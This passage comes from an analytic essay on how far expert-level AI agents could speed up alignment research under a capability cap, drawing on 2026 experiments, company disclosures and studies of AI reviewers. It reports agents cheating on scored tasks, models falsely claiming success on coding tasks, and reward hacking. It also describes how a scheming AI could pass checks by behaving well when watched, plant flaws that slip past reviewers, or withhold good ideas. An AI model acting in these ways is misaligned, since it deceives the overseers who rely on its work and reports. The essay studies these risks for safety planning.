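This makes λ for alignment impossible to estimate directly. Even a field with a good measure of progress can lack a good measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues had figures for the falling price of light, but they dropped the case because they couldn't work out which research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

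The lack of a measure could also lower λ itself. If there is a reliable score, 100,000 AIs can try different approaches and keep whatever works. Otherwise somebody has to judge every result, and much of the extra labour may produce papers that nobody can rank. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research first where results are easy to check, as in software and mathematics. This could mean that the parts of alignment that most need help are among the last to speed up.

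The other reason is that some problems may need serial insight, a chain of ideas in which each depends on the last. Adding researchers helps little if they all have to wait for the next idea. If alignment requires new concepts that must be developed in sequence, λ could be close to zero for the most important work but high for everything else.

Faster thinking would help with this in a way that more copies would not. The same 100,000 researcher-equivalents could be 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed. Each copy would then do ten years of thinking in one calendar year, and the exponent λ would apply only to the remaining tenfold advantage in numbers, so M would be 10 × 10^λ. At a λ of 0.5 that is 32, compared with 10 for copies working at human speed, and at 0.25 it is 18 compared with 3.2. Running an AI faster usually reduces the total work each chip does, and experiments and human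 reviewers would not speed up to match. But if alignment lacks serial insight, a cap that allowed fewer, faster AIs would achieve more than one that allowed the largest possible number.

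## Checking the speed-up against what AI researchers have done so far

With 100 times today's labour, a λ between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a speed-up M between about 3 and 32. In 2026, AI agents did enough research, in experiments and inside AI companies, to check part of that range. These agents were less capable than the AIs a human-level cap would allow, so AIs under a cap should be able to do anything the agents do well. The agents' failures are weaker evidence, because more capable AIs might succeed.

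### Faults that researchers can already measure

Anthropic and its fellowship programme have published at least three experiments in which AI agents do alignment research with little human help. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains a language model to remove a given fault. The agent reduced failure rates for sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions).

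In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the harder problem of training a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this work to the question of how people will supervise AIs smarter than themselves. According to the news site gentic.news, which summarised Anthropic's figures, the agents closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and the strong model's full potential, at a cost of about $18,000, while human researchers closed 23%.

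The August experiment is the most useful for estimating M. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) gave agents ten known faults to fix in small models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task.

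For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum. Another copy of Claude checked their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

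The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that starts at 60% and reaches 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 29%, while the ordinary average is 37%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent cannot score well by perfecting only the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

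The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the faults. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the share closed was 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans.

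Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The researchers submitted each idea once and could not improve it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and saw how each one scored. Picking the best-scoring method of 150 also overstates how good it is. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only because of measurement noise, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and left its general abilities intact, which suggests that eight hours without feedback is too little. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better.

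The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new wording limits the claim to "well-characterized" faults, and the revised abstract describes the human entries as "one-shot" methods.

The agents were still much cheaper per hour than the researchers, at about $4 in model use compared with $150 in pay. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each therefore cost about $130, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes only 75 hours on a single chip. Work of this kind would not run short of labour or chips under a cap.

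A shortage of good tests could limit the speed-up. People have to choose or build the tests, and some faults don't have one because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other faults may only show up when an agent works on something for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those, since no agent could try 150 fixes in a weekend.

Their records also bear on λ, because they show how much the agents duplicated one another's work. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power seeking. This duplication seems to have done little harm, since scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. On tasks with a reliable score, refining a good idea may be worth more than finding a new one. Sharing results probably helped. In a single trial on sycophancy, five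 agents who could read one another's findings closed 23.3% of the gap, while five who could not closed 17.1%.

Another test came closer to the situation under a cap, in which AIs would work on models about as capable as themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published training pipelines use hundreds of thousands or more. But the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result is weak evidence about alignment as a whole.

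Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step, and none of these attempts reached the top three. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so a low cheating rate here would not justify assuming a high usable share, q, for AIs that were trying hard.

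### Research questions without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that on many such tasks both people and AIs could miss systematic errors, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. M depends partly on a separate question, which is whether agents can produce acceptable research on such tasks at all.

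Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them, and the other was about detecting shifts in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for the conference, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

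The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made a prediction about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Reproducing other people's results is no longer much of an obstacle either. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding at about 20% of the tasks in a research-reproduction benchmark to saturating it within fifteen months.

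The agents failed on judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and, with about 110 hours left, started writing a paper arguing that no solution existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a huge leap from a few unsuccessful tests. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

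Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they weren't short of labour. A larger budget would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, but it still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

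The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and both authors found a few minor results interesting. One of these results is about alignment. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but an agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

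Two rejections are very little data. If we start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, our best guess after two rejections is 25%, and rates up to about 63% are still plausible. But the papers fell so far short that the true rate for Opus 4.8 is probably well below 25%.

### What the companies report

At AI companies, people choose the problems and AIs do much of the work, so the companies' figures measure how much AIs speed up research when people supply the judgement.

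Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

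The index measures who does the work, which is hard to convert into a speed-up. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of human working time and now took none, and everything else ran at its old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

The same disclosures suggest what share of labour alignment might get. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. The headcount example gave alignment a tenth of the chips, which is not far from what one company already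 does, although safety is a broader category than alignment.

OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, total labour would have grown about fourfold. With a λ of 0.5, that would give a twofold speed-up. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity.

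Some of the extra activity does not turn into results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic recognised this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### The outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

The best measurement of actual progress comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* summarises the findings, published on 5 November. Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration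 to the use of AI in research, and did not think growth in computing power explained it. Taken literally, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Staff estimates were much higher. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers that gentic.news describes, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. By October, some employees answering informal polls thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

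With a figure for extra labour and a figure for extra progress, anyone can work backwards to λ:

λ = ln(speed-up in progress) / ln(increase in labour).

A speed-up of 1.9 gives a λ of 0.46 if it came from four times the labour, and 0.26 if it came from 12 times. If staff overestimated and the real increase in labour was 2.5 times, λ would be 0.70. These values cover nearly the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75, so the record is consistent with that range but doesn't narrow it. The record also comes from research into making AI more capable, which has better measures of success than most alignment research.

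None of the company figures is independent. Anthropic and OpenAI measured themselves, and METR's central estimate used Anthropic's index of benchmark results. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

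### Two values of M

These results suggest using separate values of M for well-measured and open-ended research. For work with good tests, an M of about 30, near the top of the range, looks defensible for 100 times the labour. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment already found useful fixes at a small fraction of human cost, and their scores rose despite duplicated ideas. Nobody has yet compared the agents with people who could also iterate, so 30 remains a judgement.

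For open-ended work, a speed-up of 2 is a cautious starting value. METR found roughly that speed-up at a company where people still set the direction. It is generous for today's agents, whose papers the original authors rejected, but probably too low for AIs at the level of top experts.

How to combine the two values depends on whether one kind of research can replace the other. If it can, the field-years can be added. If alignment needs both kinds in fixed proportions, the slower kind limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

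| Share of today's alignment work that is well measured | M if the two kinds add up | M if alignment needs both in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 16 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 24 | 7.9 |

The right-hand column is the safer guide. A hundred excellent fixes for known faults do not tell anyone which unknown faults to look for.

### Updating M as results come in

The value for open-ended work will probably change most, and the most important number to track is how often agents' projects succeed. Suppose a human team needs 100 working days to produce a good paper, an expert needs three days to grade an agent's attempt, and experts can recognise the good ones. If a quarter of attempts succeed, each good paper takes 12 days of expert time, and the same experts get about eight times as much research done. At a 5% success rate, they get 1.7 times as much done. Below 3%, they would get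 more done by writing the papers themselves.

A simple estimate of the success rate from a few trials is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the authors accepted four papers out of ten, the estimate would be 5/12, or 42%, and the same calculation would give a speed-up of about 14. Failures by older models should count for little once newer models have their own results.

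Another early sign would be AIs getting better at judgement. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps its models and its researchers chose in research sessions. The best model chose a better step than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weak at this sort of decision, even though Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one that scored 51%, so choosing single steps well may not be enough to run a project well.

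For well-measured work, the most informative experiment would be to repeat the August comparison with human researchers who could revise their ideas after seeing the scores. If they caught up with the agents, a speed-up estimate of 30 would be too high.

Repeated outside measurements like METR's would help to estimate λ more precisely. If a later study found that progress was four times as fast with ten times the labour, the formula would give a λ of 0.60. Counts of code written, agents running or tasks that AI leads should change the estimate much less, because all of them can grow quickly while progress barely speeds up.

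## Judging whether AI-written conceptual research is right

Much open-ended alignment work is conceptual research, which people judge mainly by argument. In an afternoon, an AI could write a thousand proposals for keeping a superintelligence honest, but if 950 of them are wrong and nobody can tell which, people can't safely use any of them.

### What reviewers let through

Suppose that 5% of AI-written ideas are sound, and that reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, they would accept 40 of the 50 sound ones and 190 of the 950 unsound ones, so only 40 of the 230 accepted ideas, or 17%, would be sound. If they accepted only 2% of the unsound ideas, 19 would get through and the sound share would rise to 40 out of 59, or 68%. If they instead accepted every sound idea but still accepted 20% of the unsound ones, the share would rise only to 21%.

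In general,

sound share of accepted ideas = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of ideas that are sound before review, *s* is the share of sound ideas that reviewers accept, and *f* is the share of unsound ideas that they accept. The number of ideas cancels out, so ten times the output gives ten times as many good ideas in a pile that is just as hard to trust. With *s* at 80%:

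| Sound ideas before review | Reviewers accept 20% of unsound ideas | Reviewers accept 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 29% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |

Nobody has measured *p* for alignment ideas. In a related test, Drucker and Mahowald had language models spend thousands of rounds proposing counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and then repairing the definitions. Expert judges found many of the counterexamples invalid.

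The errors also compound. If 17% of accepted ideas are sound and their errors are independent, an argument that needs three of them to be right holds 0.5% of the time. If 68% are sound, it holds 31% of the time.

### Research people can test and research they can only argue about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research by how people can check it. His examples of empirical research include the finding that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. Conceptual research includes threat models, definitions of agency, overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. People have to act on their judgment of such work before they learn whether it is right. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance,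 but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, given how long disagreements last in philosophy, politics and forecasting. But philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true, so reviewers have some basis for judging the work. Some ideas also become testable later. Researchers debated deceptive AI for years before they had models capable enough to experiment on. A human-level cap would prevent some of these later tests, because models would stop getting more capable.

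A reader can judge a piece of work, such as a string theory textbook, by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real judgements mix them. For example, a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent is also assuming that the suspect couldn't invent such a good story, but a superintelligence could.

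For AI-written research, judging the output means having people read it, perhaps with AIs helping them break it into smaller questions. Judging the process means using an AI's behavior on problems people can check to predict its behavior on problems nobody can check. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones, and use the result to guess how it will do on problems too hard to grade. A scheming AI could defeat this method by behaving well wherever it expects a check. Researchers could also try to tell from the AI's internal states whether it is trying to get the answer right.

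Carlsmith argues that even if people could have solved alignment by themselves, this shows only that they could recognise a solution written by a person. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the answer right, but they may have no such evidence about an AI that learned to please its graders. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so whether an AI's work is "as good as a top expert's" depends on which expert grades it.

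He proposes automating empirical research first, then using a great deal of it to find out which methods of judging conceptual research are effective. AIs could run thousands of experiments on review methods, using questions whose answers the experimenters already know. He doesn't think this is circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that an AI able to do alignment research at top-expert level can be built without major conceptual advances, but he expects a safe superintelligence to require a lot of conceptual work. On that view, most of the conceptual work would happen during the cap.

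A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful. The commenter argued that companies can ultimately test capabilities research against real-world results such as revenue or chip production, and can recover from a failed attempt, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement at every level. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. That would be a severe problem in a race. It matters less under a cap, because alignment research no longer has to keep pace with capabilities, but people still need a reliable way to judge it.

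### How a safety assessment can be wrong when no AI is scheming

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case that the judging could fail without anybody noticing. It describes AI development as a series of generations. Agent N and a team of people work out how to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which helps to write the assessment of Agent N+2. Each assessment must also include a prediction of whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research. People do less of the work at each step, and the whole chain depends on the first agent being honest.

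Bowkis and colleagues focus on assessments that look convincing but are wrong. They set aside cases where agents sabotage the research, as well as cases where agents find no solution, since people would then at least know about the failure.

Judging this research is hard partly because nobody can measure alignment directly. Developers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so they run honesty tests, study small models they have deliberately made misaligned, and probe internal states. Somebody then has to judge how much these results imply about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

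A set of correct results can also add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead about once in ten million times. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models form their personalities, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%, about 500,000 times higher. Another hundred papers that use the theory would not bring that chance below 5%.

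Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They report that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but harder tasks will produce subtler ones.

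Science has usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Researchers can make second attempts while a cap lasts, but the assessment that people rely on to lift it would have to be right the first time.

### Remedies and replies

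One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns their flaws.

Another approach is to break hard judgements into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned small model apply to a large one. Putting the answers back together is also difficult, because existing methods were designed for chains of logic, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain estimates that depend on one another.

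Their most concrete idea would let people read dozens of papers rather than tens of thousands. An agent would replace a huge body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its lessons, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. This would not help if the original research was wrong, because a faithful summary would be wrong too.

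Carlsmith had given some grounds for hope a year earlier. Companies that want AIs to do biology or business strategy also need ways to judge work that has no simple score, so they will pay to develop such methods. He concedes that the methods might come too late in a race, but a cap of several years would allow time to develop them.

Capping AI at human level also weakens part of the case against automation. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the argument for a superintelligence's safety might be too alien for people to follow, but top experts should be able to follow most of what an expert-level AI writes. Approval-seeking, strange mistakes and shared assumptions could all still be problems with an expert-level AI.

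### Blind grading by experts

Reviewers can't favour an argument's author if they don't know who wrote it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested this most thoroughly in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts defending a position in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and other fields, along with critiques of those texts. Experts scored each critique, without seeing its source, on how central the disputed point was, how well the attack succeeded, and how correct and clear the critique was. The researchers reasoned that people who disagree about free will can often still agree about whether an argument on free will is any good.

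The results mostly support them. On 209 critiques that two of the researchers both rated, the second rater's scores differed from the first's by 0.139 on average, on a measure where zero means identical ratings. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208. A larger group rated 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, people with opposite views about the conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

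A mistake by an older model, Claude Opus 4, shows the difficulty reviewers face. The model was scoring a critique of a joke proof that facts can imply moral duties. In the proof, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes and the moral claim enters through the second. Claude called the critique excellent and gave it 0.9.

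Cooper and colleagues admit that blinding is imperfect because raters can often tell when a language model wrote a critique. In their data, AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a judge could score well just by recognising the style. One person also rated nearly all the critiques.

### How well AIs judge arguments now

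*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of AI reasoning on questions without checkable answers. An expanded version of the dataset, LMCA, now makes up 60% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree enough that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

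The other 40% is split equally between two tests, ACCoRD and DTBench. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about how an agent should act towards copies of itself.

| Test (August 2026) | Best reported result | Estimated ceiling |
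|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 73.6 (Claude Opus 5) | About 91 |
| DTBench | 98% correct (Claude Fable 5) | About 100% |

Scores on LMCA have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start saturating in about August 2027. If they are right, AIs that rate arguments about as well as a human expert may exist before any cap takes effect.

That would help less than it seems to. The raters in LMCA compare objections to a fixed position, but a reviewer of new research also has to notice objections that nobody has written down. A model can also be consistent and still be wrong. DTBench, where models do best, has definite right answers, so it leaves out what makes conceptual research hard to judge. None of the scores can be converted into the false-acceptance rate used in the review calculation.

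### Withheld answers, debates and planted errors

Researchers can also test a review method on problems that have already been solved. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use that AI to reach the same results. Researchers could also ask an AI trained only on older data to forecast events that have since happened. Conceptual alignment questions don't have known answers, so success on these tests is only indirect evidence that a method works for alignment. The supply of unseen results also shrinks every time a developer trains on newer data.

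In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who may be a person with much less knowledge. The hope is that exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one. But a model can be good at winning arguments without being good at reaching the right answer. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports a disconnect between models' ability to keep up a convincing dialogue and their understanding of what they are discussing. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't point to it. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they score arguments for clarity.

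Planting errors in papers comes closest to measuring *f*. An experimenter inserts known flaws into some research papers, mixes them with sound ones, and counts how many of the flawed papers reviewers accept. To be 95% confident that reviewers accept fewer than 2% of flawed papers, the experimenter would need them to catch all of about 150. If each review took an expert three days, reviewing those 150 papers would take 450 working days, or around two years of one person's time, which a field of 1,000 people could easily spare.

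*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper on this problem, proposed a blind test of this sort on AI safety researchers, but its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands. One difficulty with any such test is that people plant flaws they know about, while approval-trained AIs would tend to leave flaws that reviewers don't know about. A low *f* on planted errors is therefore a best-case estimate, but a high one would be a clear warning.

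### Why a thousand AI reviewers may count as one

If people are too slow to review everything, AIs could review each other. When a single reviewer accepts 20% of unsound ideas, two independent reviewers who must both approve an idea would accept only 4%. The gain depends on the reviewers making different mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges do. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers to a question. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they all went wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

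effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Three judges with an error correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same error correlation, *ρ*, can never raise this number above 1/*ρ*. If copies of a single model had an error correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

Results were similar for different judges on different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models together were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better. Kohli found that the difficulty of the questions accounted for only a small part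 of the panel's shortfall.

Training a model again does little to help. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one small model from different random starting points, and adding the second copy to a panel raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Changing the design may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. More capable AIs may share even more errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer. That is a bad sign for a cap that leaves a handful of companies running many copies of a few expert-level AIs.

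Correlation between reviewers' errors greatly changes the review calculation. The table assumes the same reviewers and the same 5% share of sound ideas, and requires two reviewers to approve each idea.

| Reviewers | Unsound ideas accepted | Sound ideas accepted | Sound share of accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 20% | 80% | 17% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 64% | 46% |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 13% | 73% | 23% |
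| Two copies, correlation 0.9 | 18% | 78% | 18% |

The 0.56 comes from judging everyday answers, so applying it to alignment research is a guess, but the table suggests adding reviewers whose mistakes differ, even if they are individually worse. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of a panel of six leading models, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five much weaker ones, although the three best models alone still gave more accurate majority verdicts. Human experts are probably the most valuable addition, which is a reason to have them check a sample of the AIs' verdicts.

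### From the review calculation to q

The calculation gives two candidates for q, the usable share. In the first example, 4% of all the ideas that AIs produce are both sound and accepted, and 17% of the accepted ideas are sound. The 17% figure is the better choice, because the speed-up of 2 for open-ended research measures progress and so already leaves out failed attempts. Multiplying it by 4% would remove those failures twice. Even 17% is generous, because nobody knows which of the accepted ideas are sound.

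For conceptual research, reasonable starting values are:

- **Low: 0.15.** One round of review, or many rounds by copies of the same model.
- **Middle: 0.25.** Reviews by separately trained AIs with correlated errors.
- **High: 0.7.** Reviewers who accept only about 2% of unsound ideas, as shown by planted errors.

All three figures assume that 5% of ideas are sound, which is an illustrative number. If 20% were sound, the figures for the same reviewers would be about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Research with reliable tests should have a higher q, perhaps 0.8, since Anthropic's automated fixes for known faults also worked on tests that the agents had never seen.

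Human-written research needs the same adjustment. If 20% of human ideas are sound and the same reviewers judge them, half of the accepted work is sound, so today's field produces half a field-year of sound work each year. An M of 2 with a q of 0.25 gives the same amount. In that case the AIs would add nothing to conceptual research until reviewing improved, and working on reviewing would help more than asking for more ideas.

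More output can also lower q directly, because hurried reviewers miss more errors. If a large increase in papers raised the false acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, the share of accepted ideas that are sound would fall from 17% to under 10%.

Scheming would be worse, because the AI would write its flawed ideas to get past reviewers. If reviewers accepted all of them, the sound share would drop to 4%. The AI could also hold back its good ideas, and reviewers couldn't detect that by reading what it did write. Someone who thinks scheming is 30% likely under a cap, and that it would leave q at about 0.04, should cut the middle value from 0.25 to about 0.19. That value is an average over cases with and without scheming. In the 30% of cases with scheming, almost none of the conceptual research would be usable, and reviewers might believe that most of it was.

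## Separating problems that need superhuman systems from problems that do not

Sound alignment research can still be useless for aligning a superintelligence. A training method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users is worth having, but it may not help predict how a much smarter AI would behave once it could get away with breaking the rules. Estimating r, the relevant share, requires sorting the known alignment problems by when they first appear, then judging how far the work on each would carry over.

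### Sorting the problems

The first test for each problem is whether today's models show it. If they don't, the second is whether a model as capable as a top human expert would. Any remaining problem arises only in systems smarter than their overseers, so researchers can't observe it while a cap holds.

A problem that appears early may still change later, so it is worth asking whether each fix would work if nobody could judge the AI's answers and the AI could defeat the people running it.

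| Problem | First appears | What a cap leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Today's models | Cheats that no reviewer could recognise |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal states) | Today's models | Reading an AI that can disguise its internal states |
| Scheming | Crude forms today, probably the real thing at human level | A schemer far cleverer than the people looking for it |
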